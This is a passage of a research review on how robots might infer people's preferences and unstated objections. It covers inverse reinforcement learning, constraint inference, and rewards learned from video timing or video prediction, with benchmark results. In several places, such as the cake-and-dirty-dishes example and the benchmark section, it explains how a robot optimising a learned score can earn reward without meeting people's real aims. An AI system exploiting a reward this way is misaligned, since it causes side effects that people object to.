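| APRICOT-NonInteractive | Earlier arrangements and current shelves | 53% |
| TidyBot-Random | One earlier arrangement | 44% |
| ConSOR | Current shelves | 37% |

The first three models in the table use GPT-4 and were not trained on the benchmark, yet they beat every model that was, including three that scored between 23% and 28%. General knowledge about where things belong therefore seems to matter a lot, and the person's own arrangements add to it. Newer language models may do better, but even a perfect model might not reach 100%, because people don't always put the same thing in the same place. One person in the data put a jar of peanut butter on different shelves at different times.

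ContextSortLM had trouble with crowded shelves. It relied too much on its summary of the person's preferences and sometimes grouped objects that didn't belong together. It was also sensitive to odd placements. For example, it could treat a coffee mug once left in the fridge as evidence of a preference, when most people would assume it was a mistake.

The accuracy score counts all mistakes equally, unlike household safety benchmarks, which distinguish harmful mistakes from harmless ones. A jar on the wrong shelf counts as much as a bottle of shampoo in the vegetable drawer. Ramachandruni and Chernova therefore also asked 108 people to study someone's earlier arrangements and judge what four of the models had done. Depending on the type of furniture, 38% to 61% of raters thought ContextSortLM had matched the person's preferences perfectly.

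The raters tolerated most differences in where things went. They were stricter about irrelevant objects in places with a special purpose, such as the vegetable drawer, or in places that were easy to reach. This is the benchmark's closest measure of objections, and it suggests that people mind only a small share of the placements they wouldn't have chosen. But the raters were guessing on behalf of a stranger, and nobody asked the people who had arranged the shelves which mistakes would bother them.

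### Why people put things where they do

In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026) studied why people arrange objects as they do. They asked 63 people to place objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room, both from scratch and by changing an existing layout. Participants rated how satisfied they were with each result and how far they agreed with 12 statements about their choices, such as "I placed each item based on my everyday routine".

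The statements covered four reasons for putting an object somewhere, which were that it fits the space, suits the person's routine, is near things used for the same purpose, or is where most people would expect to find it. Fashae and colleagues tested how well each reason predicted satisfaction. When a person's rating for fit was one standard deviation higher, the odds of greater satisfaction were about three times as high. The odds were similar for keeping related things together and nearly doubled for convenience. For common expectations they were 1.6 times as high, but this difference could have been due to chance.

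Fashae and colleagues suggest that common expectations still matter because they work as a filter. People rule out some places because of ideas about safety, hygiene and what is normal, then choose among the rest for other reasons. One participant mentioned making sure perishable food went in the fridge or a cupboard, not on the counter, where it would spoil. The researchers also note that common expectations overlap with the other reasons, which makes the separate effect of these expectations harder to detect.

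If the filter explanation is right, objections are harder to learn from arrangements. When everyone keeps bleach away from food, no layout in the data breaks the rule, so the data can't show how unhappy people would be if one did. The strongest objections may therefore explain the least about how one person's kitchen differs from another's.

The layouts otherwise differed a lot. Fashae and colleagues measured the overlap between two people's layouts as the number of placements they shared divided by the number of distinct placements across both. The average was 0.27, so two people put roughly four in ten objects in the same place. It was 0.33 in kitchens and 0.22 in living rooms. A robot that copied the typical home would therefore put most of a person's things somewhere she wouldn't have chosen, though the study didn't test how much she would mind.

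Fashae and colleagues also built a planner that scores a layout on each of the four reasons, then adds up the scores using weights from a person's questionnaire answers. In a test with four participants, it put between 40% and 90% of the objects where the participant had. Because it relies on a questionnaire, this isn't passive observation. The planner also treats common expectations as one more weight rather than as a filter.

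The difference between a weight and a constraint could matter for safety. One participant's answers gave a weight of 0.40 to convenience and only 0.08 to common expectations. Suppose that moving the bleach next to the bread would raise the convenience score by 0.1 and lower the common expectations score by 0.3. The move would add 0.04 to the weighted total and subtract 0.024, so the planner would make it. This participant may have rated common expectations low because keeping bleach away from food was too obvious to think about. A constraint against storing bleach with food would rule out the move however convenient it was.

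### From wants to objections

Protecting whatever is common is the simplest way to infer objections from an arrangement, but it can block changes that nobody objects to. A robot that sees many intact vases and no broken ones could conclude that vases should stay intact. Shah points out that the same rule would lead it to stop people from putting up warning signs near cliffs, because most cliffs don't have one.

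Most cliffs would have no sign even if nobody objected to signs, because signs cost money and few people walk near most cliffs. A missing sign is therefore almost no evidence that people object, unlike an intact vase in a busy house, which would be surprising if nobody cared about it. Suppose people put up a sign at 1 cliff in 100 when nobody objects. The probability that a given cliff has no sign is then 0.99 if people don't object and at most 1 if they do, so a missing sign is at most 1.01 times as likely if people object.

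The same test works indoors. In a home with small children, the knives may be on a high rack even though the drawer next to the chopping board would be easier to reach. If nobody minded where the knives were, they would probably have ended up in the drawer, so finding them on the rack is evidence that someone objects to keeping them in the drawer. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the owner may just like how the rack looks. To tell these explanations apart, the robot would have to know that children live there and that knives are dangerous to them, which a photograph of the kitchen may not show.

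People sometimes arrange objects to express an objection. They hang a low rope around a lawn, or leave a chair in a parking space they have cleared of snow. Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2023), in *People can use the placement of objects to infer communicative goals*, argue that such objects work because people ask why someone would put them there. Anyone could step over the rope or move the chair, so people conclude that the object is meant to send a message.

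In one experiment described in Lopez-Brau's dissertation, a farmer doesn't mind hikers taking pears but wants to protect the pomegranates. Before leaving, the farmer puts one, two or three boulders in front of the pomegranate trees. The researchers told half of the 80 participants that hikers would think the boulders were part of the landscape, and the other half that hikers would know the farmer had put them there.

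In the first group, participants took a single boulder to mean that the farmer didn't expect hikers to want pomegranates very much. In the second group, they thought that hikers might well want the pomegranates but would understand the message and cooperate. More boulders suggested to participants that the farmer expected less cooperation. The researchers' model predicted these judgements with a correlation of 0.97. In a version of the model where hikers ignored the effort of getting round the boulders, the correlation fell to 0.29.

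The participants in this experiment already knew that the farmer objected. But Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger also found that people could infer what an object's placement meant without an existing convention, both in the United States and among the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon. So people can infer an objection directly from an arrangement that someone designed to show it.

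But people put up ropes and boulders only where they expect others to do something they would mind, so they usually don't mark the objections that are too obvious to mention. Alice doesn't rope off her vase, because it wouldn't occur to her that anyone might walk through it.

For most household objects, an arrangement shows what someone chose but not how much they would mind a different choice. If Alice keeps moving her peanut butter from shelf to shelf, a robot can infer that she doesn't mind much where it goes. If her mugs are always by the kettle, she may insist on it, or she may never have considered another spot. The robot would learn more by watching what she does after a guest puts a mug somewhere else.

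## Inferring rewards and prohibitions from watched behaviour

If a guest leaves a mug on the windowsill and Alice gets up to put it back by the kettle, she probably cares where it goes. A robot that arrives an hour later finds the mug by the kettle and learns much less. By watching people, an observer can see how often they do things, in what order, and which easier options they pass up.

In an online discussion, someone asked how RLSP compared with recording lots of people for months or years and running IRL on the recordings. Rohin Shah guessed that IRL would do significantly better because it would have far more data. Lengthening RLSP's horizon might take fewer resources than recording people for longer, but Shah didn't expect that to make up the difference. Shah also considers RLSP more fragile, since a slight error in the dynamics, the features or the list of possible actions can cause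 a large error in the inferred reward.

Shah thought RLSP's status quo bias might limit the harm from an agent that pursued the inferred reward too single-mindedly, but still expected either method to give bad results if used that way.

### When the actions are missing

Standard IRL requires data on what people did as well as what happened, but video rarely includes a record of their actions. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) distinguishes methods that fill in the missing actions from methods that work without them.

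Researchers train an inverse dynamics model to fill in the actions missing from a recording. The robot tries out many actions and records the state before and after each one. The model learns to infer the action from the two states, and can then label the actions in a recording of someone else. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis report that this approach was prominent in early work and has since become less common.

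It fails when two actions lead to the same state, as with the locked door, and when people do things the robot has never tried or can't do with its own body. A simpler option is to assume how the actions work. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, used videos of a person moving a cup and a hammer. They assumed the person set each object's velocity directly, and calculated the velocities from the object's path. This is good enough for learning where a cup may go, but it wouldn't show how hard someone had pulled on a stuck drawer.

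The other approach ignores actions and uses how much time people spend in each state. Early versions grew out of GAIL, the imitation method that Lindner and colleagues compared with Deep RLSP. A discriminator network learns to tell the learner's states from the person's, and the learner earns reward for states that the discriminator classifies as the person's. But the discriminator changes throughout training, and *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) points out that it can't be used afterwards to train a new policy from scratch. The robot learns to copy the behaviour without recovering a reward function that would explain it.

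Ni and colleagues designed f-IRL to produce a reward as well. Let $\rho_E(s)$ be the share of time that the person spends in state $s$, and $\rho_\theta(s)$ the share for a simulated person who pursues the reward $r_\theta$. The algorithm adjusts $\theta$ until the two match. It can use several measures of how far apart they are, and for one common choice, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the gradient is

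$$\nabla_\theta L = -\frac{1}{\alpha T}\, \mathrm{cov}_{\tau}\Big(\sum_{t} \frac{\rho_E(s_t)}{\rho_\theta(s_t)},\ \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)\Big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $\alpha$ sets how randomly the simulated person behaves, and the covariance is taken over simulated trajectories. The algorithm moves $\theta$ against this gradient, which raises the reward of trajectories through states that the real person visits more often than the simulated person does.

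In a one-step example, a person chooses between a paved path and a lawn, each with its own reward. If the real person takes the path 90% of the time and the simulated person 50%, the ratios are 1.8 for the path and 0.2 for the lawn. With $\alpha = 1$, the update raises the path's reward by 0.4 times the learning rate and lowers the lawn's by the same amount. The 0.4 is the difference between how often the real and simulated people choose each option, so the updates stop once their choices match.

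In tests on four simulated robots, this version of f-IRL reached 82% to 94% of the expert's score after seeing one expert trajectory. To check whether the reward would work for a different body, Ni and colleagues learned it from a four-legged "ant" running forwards, then gave it to an ant with two shrunken, disabled legs. The disabled ant scored 141 with this reward, 146 with one learned by an older IRL method, and 316 with the true reward. It scored −30 when it used a policy copied by GAIL. In this test, the learned rewards transferred to the new body better than copied behaviour did, but gave less than half the score of the true reward.

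Matching states has a weakness that more data can't fix. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) notes that it is fairly easy to construct two different policies that spend the same share of time in every state. Suppose a toddler keeps taking an heirloom off a shelf and his mother keeps putting it back. An observer who records only where the heirloom is would get the same totals if the mother were taking it down and the toddler were putting it back.

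It also can't distinguish objections from lack of interest. If the simulated person sometimes wanders into a dull corner of the garden and the real person never does, the corner's reward falls, just as the lawn's does. To tell the two apart, the observer has to check whether the person had any reason to go there.

### Looking for rewards that people pass up

Inverse constraint learning starts with a reward that people are known to pursue, such as getting across a park quickly, and predicts what they would do if nothing were forbidden. If they consistently avoid something that would have earned them more reward, there is probably a rule against it.

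Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how strong this evidence is. They assume a world without randomness, where the probability of a path $\xi$ is proportional to the exponential of its reward $R(\xi)$. Under a set of constraints $C$, paths that break a constraint have a probability of zero, and the others have

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi' \text{ allowed by } C} e^{R(\xi')}$$

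Forbidding something removes terms from the sum $Z(C)$, which makes every remaining path more likely. If the forbidden paths had a total probability of $p$ before, the new sum is $1 - p$ times the old one. For $N$ independent paths that all obey the constraint, the likelihood therefore rises by a factor of

$$\frac{P(\xi_1, \dots, \xi_N \mid C)}{P(\xi_1, \dots, \xi_N \mid \text{no constraint})} = \left(\frac{1}{1-p}\right)^N$$

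Suppose that, without a prohibition, 30% of people's paths through a park would cross a lawn, and an observer sees ten people walk through without crossing it. This is about 35 times as likely if the lawn is forbidden as if it is allowed. If the lawn is out of the way and only 1% of paths would cross it, the same observation is only 1.1 times as likely. The observer would need to see about 355 people avoid that lawn for equally strong evidence.

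An intact vase was informative only if Alice had a reason to walk through it, and the same reasoning applies here. But this time the observer has seen the ten paths and doesn't have to add up all the pasts that might have produced the grass.

Unlike a negative weight, however, a constraint is ruled out by a single violation. If one child runs across the lawn, the observations have zero probability under a constraint against crossing it, no matter how many other people walked round. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. This is a serious restriction in a home, because people sometimes slip and most objections can be outweighed.

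Likelihood alone also favours forbidding far too much. If we observed ten paths, the rule that best explains them would forbid going anywhere else. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one remedy, which is to subtract a penalty for the size of the constraint set from the likelihood. Scobee and Sastry instead add one constraint at a time, always choosing the one that rules out the most remaining probability, and stop when the improvement becomes too small. They prove that the resulting set rules out at least 63% as much probability as the best set with the same number of constraints.

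The stopping rule also limits which constraints the method can find. Scobee and Sastry measure the improvement per path, which equals $-\ln(1-p)$, and they stopped when it fell to 0.1. A new constraint therefore has to rule out at least 9.5% of the paths that the model still predicts. The first lawn passes with 0.36 and the second fails with 0.01. Because this measure doesn't grow with the number of paths, the second lawn would fail even after a million people had walked round it. In one of their grid worlds, the method missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because hardly anyone heading for the goal would have wanted to. Rules against things people are seldom tempted to do are the hardest to learn this way, and many unstated objections are of that kind.

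Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The method treated the floor as a grid of one-foot squares and inferred which were off limits. It marked enough of the obstacle's squares to make people unlikely to enter the rest of them, but it also marked three squares that weren't part of the obstacle.

To get the reward for this test, the researchers first recorded people crossing the same floor with no obstacle, but a household robot rarely gets to see how people behaved before an objection existed. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, so these methods generally assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints.

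If the assumed reward is wrong, the method can infer a rule that doesn't exist. Suppose people walk round the lawn because they like to pass the bakery on the far side. An observer who assumes that everyone wants the shortest route might expect 30% of them to cross the grass if it were allowed. After seeing ten people walk round, the observer would have 35-to-1 evidence for a rule against crossing.

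### Points of no return

Even with the right reward and plenty of data, the inferred constraint may not be the one people had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a driver who goes through a forest without hitting a tree. The driver's rule is to avoid hitting a tree. But a careful driver also avoids states where a crash has become unavoidable, such as being a metre from a tree at high speed. In control theory, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, including failure itself, is called the backward reachable tube.

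Qadri and colleagues prove that the best behaviour is the same whether the driver avoids only the crash or the whole tube. Anyone who enters the tube will end up crashing, and the tube includes the crash itself, so a driver avoids crashing exactly when they stay out of the tube. We therefore can't tell from safe demonstrations which of the two rules the driver was following.

They then show that an ideal constraint learner would infer the tube if the expert and an unconstrained agent both behave randomly enough to visit every state open to them. The learner forbids the states that the agent sometimes enters and the expert never does, and under that condition these are exactly the states in the tube.

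Qadri and colleagues tested how close a real learner gets by simulating a car driving around a circular obstacle while outside forces pushed it about. One version of the car had roughly twice as much control over its speed and steering as the other. They gave the learner about 200 demonstrations from each version and separately calculated the true tubes. The inferred regions resembled the tubes, and the region was larger for the less agile car, although the obstacle was the same size. The tube for a very agile car is hardly bigger than the obstacle, and Qadri and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier researchers, who mostly used agile systems, assumed they were recovering the obstacle itself.

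This matters when a robot learns from people but moves differently from them. Suppose someone pushes a heavy trolley down a narrow corridor towards a vase. At 2 metres per second, and slowing by at most 1 metre per second every second, the trolley needs 2 metres to stop, so a careful person would slow down before getting that close. A robot that can brake four times as hard needs only half a metre from the same speed, but it would learn to keep the longer distance. In a small flat, it might conclude that it can't do its job at all.

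This is less of a problem when the people the robot watches can stop almost instantly. The robot then learns a region not much bigger than the vase, and it can work out its own stopping distance from there.

The result also affects what the robot would report as objectionable. The vase is still intact in nearly all the states in the trolley's tube, other than the collision itself. Alice objects to a broken vase, and would object to a fast trolley only because it would go on to break the vase. For future work, Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from systems that move in different ways, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. This would keep the broken vase and drop a particular speed at a particular distance, which only some of the constraints would forbid.

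### Shared rules and individual aims

Watching several people could also help distinguish rules from personal tastes. The RLSP paper suggested looking for what stays constant when people use the same room for different purposes.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026; not Rohin Shah) does something similar with recorded paths. It assumes that there are several types of people, each with its own reward, and one set of constraints that everybody obeys. The paths are not labelled by type, so the algorithm, MOCI, alternates between estimating how likely each path is to have come from each type and improving its estimate of each type's reward. It then forbids the unvisited states whose removal makes all the paths together more likely.

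The algorithm was tested in a small grid with grass, rocks and water. Ten paths came from simulated walkers who love grass and ten from walkers who love rocks, and neither group could enter the water. The algorithm inferred both preferences and marked the water as forbidden. Its error on a 5-by-5 grid was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a successor to Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 for the neural-network method in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020). If each cell counts as either right or wrong, these errors correspond to less than one, about six and nine wrong cells out of 25, respectively.

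It isn't clear that MOCI did better than the older methods because it separated the two types of walker, though. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues also ran MOCI on mixed paths while assuming only one type. Over 50 runs, the average error was 0.027 with one type and 0.023 with two, a tiny difference given how much the runs varied. MOCI's advantage may come mostly from learning the rewards from the paths, since the method based on Scobee and Sastry's takes the reward as given. A stronger test would use people whose aims conflict so much that no single reward could describe them all.

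MOCI also marked some ordinary cells as forbidden because no walker had gone there. RLSP made the opposite mistake with the far-away vase, which the robot broke. MOCI's mistake is safer for the vase, but a robot that treats every unused corner of a house as forbidden won't be able to clean the house. More varied errands would reduce the problem by giving people reasons to go to more places.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues list two other limitations of MOCI. A user has to specify how many types of people there are, and the method can learn only absolute prohibitions, so it can't represent a speed limit that drivers usually keep to but sometimes break. A household rule against eating on the sofa is probably more like that speed limit than an absolute prohibition.

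### Learning what is forbidden without seeing it happen

An observer could learn prohibitions more easily if it saw people break them, but people don't want to cause damage, such as smashing a vase, to provide examples. Many constraint learners try out forbidden behaviour in a simulator or during training. Others use a fixed set of recordings that includes violations. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses imagined violations instead.

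Their algorithm, CF-KKT, first learns a model of the dynamics from safe demonstrations. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, changes the actions slightly, and uses the model to predict what would have happened. If the change would have earned more reward than the expert got, counting reward after the stretch, the algorithm treats the predicted stretch as evidence of something forbidden. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is correct if the expert behaves perfectly and the predictions are accurate, because such an expert would not have passed up a better option that was allowed.

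Suppose Alice takes six steps to reach the door, and the model predicts that a route through the middle of the room would take four. At least one of those four steps must be off limits. This comparison doesn't show which one, so the algorithm raises the average "forbidden" score across all four. Other imagined routes and the places where Alice has walked then help to narrow down which steps are forbidden.

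This requires less of the world model than Deep RLSP does, because the model only has to predict that the route would have been quicker, without having to predict that the vase would break. Even if the model wrongly showed Alice passing through an undamaged vase, the algorithm would still learn that she was avoiding something. But the model still has to correctly predict the effects of actions the expert didn't take, which is a known weakness of such models. Keeping the changes small and the stretches short limits the errors.

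Zhang and colleagues tested CF-KKT on four simulated mazes with hidden obstacles. They measured the overlap between the inferred and true obstacles, where 1 is a perfect match. CF-KKT averaged 0.71, and the best earlier method that learns from fixed recordings averaged 0.43, even though that method also received recordings that could contain violations. On five simulated robot tasks, policies trained with CF-KKT's constraints violated the true constraints 35% to 97% less often than policies trained with the earlier method's constraints. The largest reduction was for an ant-like robot, from 88 violations in 1,000 steps to 3, with about a tenth less reward.

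In its main tests, the algorithm has to be given the reward, as in most of this work. It also relies on the expert being close to optimal. If Alice wanders round the edge of the room because she is on the phone, every shorter route will look like one she was avoiding.

Human demonstrations make the task harder. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) recorded 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks, in which people steered simulated robots with a keyboard without breaking any of the hidden constraints. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, estimates how similar each state is to the demonstrated ones and limits how much reward the robot can expect from unfamiliar states, without trying to list the constraints. They compared it with VICRL, a constraint learner introduced in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in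 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and with SAC, a standard algorithm that optimises for the task and ignores safety. The table gives the average safety cost per episode, with the task reward in brackets.

| Task | SAC, no constraints | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 49 (27) | 63 (22) | 34 (5) | 0 (11) |
| Circle within boundaries | 392 (59) | 5 (26) | 29 (27) | 0 (24) |
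| Press the right buttons | 299 (19) | 35 (−14) | 70 (−4) | 0 (14) |
| Push an object to a goal | 245 (1.5) | 56 (−9) | 57 (−0.6) | 0 (7.5) |

Both learners did well on the second task, where the only constraint is a simple boundary. On the other tasks, they either broke the constraints often or gave up most of the task reward, and on the first task VICRL did worse than an agent that had learned nothing about safety. The people were safe and effective every time, but forty demonstrations weren't enough for these algorithms to learn to do the same.

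Constraint learning has worked much better when designers knew what kind of rule to look for. Qiu and colleagues reduce each video, recorded with depth, to a few tracked points on each object. In most tasks, they consider only limits on the distance between things and limits on an object's angle. They assume that people move objects along the shortest path they can. If someone moves a cup around an obstacle, the algorithm looks for the distance limit that would make this detour the shortest allowed route.

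In one simulated task, a robot arm had to carry a cup past an obstacle without tilting it more than 30 degrees. Using limits learned from demonstrations, the arm reached the goal, avoided the obstacle and obeyed those limits in all 1,000 trials. Qiu and colleagues gave the same demonstrations to an IRL method that learns a reward but no constraints. It also reached the goal every time, but avoided the obstacle in only 2% of trials. This comparison covers only one reward learner, and a reward with a large enough penalty near the obstacle could have produced the safe path. Still, it shows that a learned reward can capture a person's goal without the precautions they took in reaching it.

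In the videos of a person pouring from a cup, tilting the cup is wrong while carrying it but necessary while pouring, so a single rule for the whole video would have to allow tilting throughout. Qiu and colleagues therefore had the algorithm work out where to divide each demonstration into stages, with separate constraints for each stage. A real robot arm then followed the learned rules in all five pouring trials and all five trials of a similar task with a hammer.

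The designers had still decided that distances and angles mattered, and had described the possible stages in advance. Within those choices, the algorithm could estimate, to within a few centimetres, how far to keep the cup from an obstacle, but it could not have inferred that the person also minded the noise of putting the cup down.

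## Treating the order of video frames as a sign of value

Even the most reliable of these constraint learners needed a designer to decide that distances and angles mattered. Many robotics researchers avoid this step by using time as the label. People usually act on purpose, so the scene in a video of someone doing a task should get closer to what that person wanted as the video goes on. A frame's position in the video would then measure how good the scene is, and nobody would have to record actions, choose features or rate anything.

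The idea works well for teaching robots skills. It is less promising for inferring what people would object to, because the later frames of a video show whatever happened, whether or not anyone wanted it.

### Time as a measure of progress

Time and value match exactly in one simple case, which Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, use to justify their method. Suppose a person loses one point for every step until she reaches her goal, and always takes the quickest route. At step $t$ of a video that lasts $T$ steps, she still has $T - t$ points to lose:

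$$V(s_t) = -(T - t)$$

Each frame is therefore worth one point more than the frame before it. A network that can estimate the time between two frames can also estimate how much more the second one is worth.

TimeRewarder learns to predict this temporal distance. For frames $u$ and $v$ of a video with $T$ frames, the target is

$$d_{uv} = \frac{v - u}{T - 1}$$

In a 61-frame video, going from frame 11 to frame 41 gives 0.5, and going back gives −0.5. Training uses both orders, so the network also gets examples of what losing progress might look like. Most pairs are of frames close together in time, because the robot's reward at each step is the predicted distance from its last camera image to its new one. In the main tests, the robot also earned a bonus for completing the task, so it wasn't learning from video alone.

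Liu and colleagues tested this on ten tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm, with 100 videos of a scripted expert for each task. After 200,000 steps of practice, TimeRewarder beat every other method of learning rewards from video on nine of the ten tasks. It also beat Meta-World's own hand-written reward on nine. On three tasks, Liu and colleagues replaced the 100 videos with one from the simulator and 20 of people doing the same job in real life, and the combination worked much better than either source alone.

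Removing the reversed pairs sharply reduced performance on two tasks where the arm often fails to grasp an object. In another comparison, a robot moved its arm as if opening a window but never touched the handle. Two earlier methods rewarded this motion because it resembled opening the window, while TimeRewarder's estimate rose only when a robot moved the window.

The method has trouble with tasks that go back and forth. Suppose a hand reaches out to open a drawer and later passes through the same position on its way back. The first image is four steps from the goal and the second is one step away, but they look the same, so the network learns the average, 2.5, for both. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the network several recent frames instead of one.

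*RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) applies the same idea to over 7,000 hours of video, including real robots, simulated robots and people filming their own hands. The model reads an instruction, looks at a few frames and predicts how many seconds remain until the task is complete. The labels come from the timestamps, but recordings often continue after the task is finished, so each clip also needs a completion time. The researchers used the end of the clip by default and trimmed the clips in some datasets by a fixed share or duration.

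A model trained this way can infer the time from a frame's position in the sequence without using what the frame shows. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues picked frames at irregular intervals and shuffled their order during training. They also stopped the model from basing its estimate for one frame on its estimates for the others.

When ranking attempts at unfamiliar tasks from better to worse, RynnValue scored 0.704, where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct ranking. The best earlier model, which had learned from comparisons between attempts, scored 0.655. When real robots practised with RynnValue's rewards, they succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the strongest alternative. Using RynnValue to choose between possible actions raised a robot's success rate from 67.5% to 80% without any retraining.

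### Rewarding what a video model expects

A video can also serve as an example of what normal behaviour looks like, without any assumption that later frames are better. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to predict the next frame of expert videos. Their method, VIPER, then rewards an agent for producing frames that the model finds likely:

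$$r_t = \ln p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) + \beta\, r_t^{\text{explore}}$$

The second term rewards exploration. Escontrela and colleagues explain why it is needed with the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The single most likely sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but nobody would ever see it. An agent that only maximised likelihood could get stuck in a similarly unrealistic pattern, and when they removed the exploration term, their agent's behaviour did collapse.

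The 28 tasks used to test VIPER involved simulated bodies, Atari games and a robot arm. VIPER did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward in the simulated-body and Atari tasks, and better than them in the robot arm tasks, where the true reward arrives only after a long series of correct actions.

VIPER seems better suited to learning objections than a progress score because it penalizes events that are unlikely in expert videos, but these can include harmless events. Expert videos contain few broken vases, so a frame in which one breaks should be unlikely. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the vase staying whole and 0.001 to it breaking. The rewards are about −0.1 and −6.9, so the agent has a good reason to avoid breaking it. If nobody in the videos switches on a certain lamp, switching it on could also have a probability of 0.001 and bring the same penalty.

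In the videos of the Atari game Pong, the experts never let their opponent score, so the video model was trained only on frames with a zero on that side of the scoreboard. As soon as the opponent scored a point, the agent started to behave erratically. Covering the scoreboard made the agent more stable. The model had no way to infer that the players cared about the ball and not about how the digits looked.

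VIPER could also reward doing nothing. The robot arms in the videos started slowly, so consecutive frames were almost identical, and the video model gave a high likelihood to an arm that stayed still. Escontrela and colleagues fixed this by using only every fourth frame.

### The cake and the dishes

Suppose a video shows Alice baking a cake. At the start, ingredients are on the counter and the sink is empty. At the end, a cake is on the table and the sink is full of dirty dishes. The cake and the dirty dishes both appear later in the video, but Alice wanted only the cake.

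Let $c$ measure how far the cake has got and $m$ how full the sink is, with both rising steadily from 0 to 1. A model that has to predict progress from these two features could use

$$\text{progress} = a\,c + b\,m, \qquad a + b = 1$$

Any such pair of weights fits the video perfectly. If the model learns 0.5 for each, a robot that bakes the cake and leaves the mess scores 1. A robot that bakes it and washes up scores only 0.5, the same as one that dirties every dish and bakes nothing.

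More videos would help somewhat, because some people wash up as they go, and in their videos the sink stays empty as the cake gets closer to being ready. Fitting those videos as well would reduce $b$, but not below zero, and the model needs a negative weight to represent an objection.

The weight could become negative if the videos ran until people had washed up, since full sinks would then come before empty ones. But someone may have eaten the cake by then. If so, the model would learn that a plate of crumbs is better than a cake, which is the wrong ranking for a robot baking for a party.

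RynnValue is at least given the instruction, so it is less likely to confuse baking with washing up. But it predicts how long the cake will take, and a full sink is evidence that the cake is nearly ready. The prediction can be accurate without containing any information about whether Alice minds the dishes. VIPER's video model would predict that the sink fills up, so a robot that kept it empty would get less reward. State-only IRL can do better if its simulated cook also dirties dishes, because wanting a cake is then enough to explain the full sink.

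Even a perfect measure of progress would not protect Alice's vase. In the case that Liu and colleagues use as their justification, only the number of steps left to the goal matters, and breaking the vase doesn't add any steps to reaching the purple door. A robot with this reward would avoid damage only if the damage delayed its task.

### How well current models notice setbacks

Some damage does delay the task, and a good progress model should at least detect that. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 114 methods in November 2026 and tested 27 models, including general-purpose ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting tasks. The videos had labels for when each robot gained or lost progress.

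Researchers often test a progress model by checking whether its scores rise over time during successful attempts. Liu and colleagues tested TimeRewarder this way, for example. Liang and colleagues included a clock in their tests, and it got a perfect score on this measure while detecting no setbacks.

| Model | Agreement with elapsed time | Setbacks detected | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
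| Clock | 1.00 | 0% | No alarms |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.81 | 4% | 21% |
| RynnValue-4B | 0.46 | 51% | 15% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 27% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.93 | 24% | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 24% | 74% |

The first column covers successful attempts only, and the last two models saw each video as a sequence of frames. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best balance between catching setbacks and avoiding false alarms, but it missed about three-quarters of the setbacks. When it compared two frames at a time, it caught 36% of them, and only a third of its alarms were real. RynnValue caught half of the setbacks, but few of its alarms were real.

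Liang and colleagues plotted nine models' scores for a video in which a robot that is supposed to put books back knocks over the whole shelf. Five models gave lower scores when the shelf fell, but two ended up with higher scores than before.

The general-purpose models were much better at detecting that a robot had dropped something than that it had put something in the wrong place. A drop looks like a setback, whereas an object placed neatly in the wrong spot looks like progress unless the model checks the instruction. Most side effects that people object to will be even harder to detect, because the instruction doesn't mention them.

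The models were more reliable at comparing finished attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol's final score identified the most complete attempt at least three-quarters of the time, while a random choice would have done so less than half the time. That is accurate enough for selecting training videos, but training a robot to maximise such a score is much riskier, because practice will push the robot towards behaviour that scores well even when it doesn't accomplish the task. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment on a real robot in which learned rewards gave too much credit to unsafe behaviour that human evaluators rejected.

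This benchmark gives or withdraws credit only for conditions that the instruction implies. If the robot had put all the books back but broken a vase on the way, the correct score would still have been full marks. A model could therefore score perfectly on the benchmark and be no help in preventing a robot from breaking vases.

### Accidents that the footage leaves out

Researchers usually train these models on videos of successful attempts. Liang and colleagues note that the large collections of robot recordings are mostly successful demonstrations. For the simulated bodies, Escontrela and colleagues recorded 1,000 attempts at each task by an agent that had already mastered it, and kept only the best 50. This makes sense for teaching a skill, but it leaves out most of the evidence about what can go wrong.

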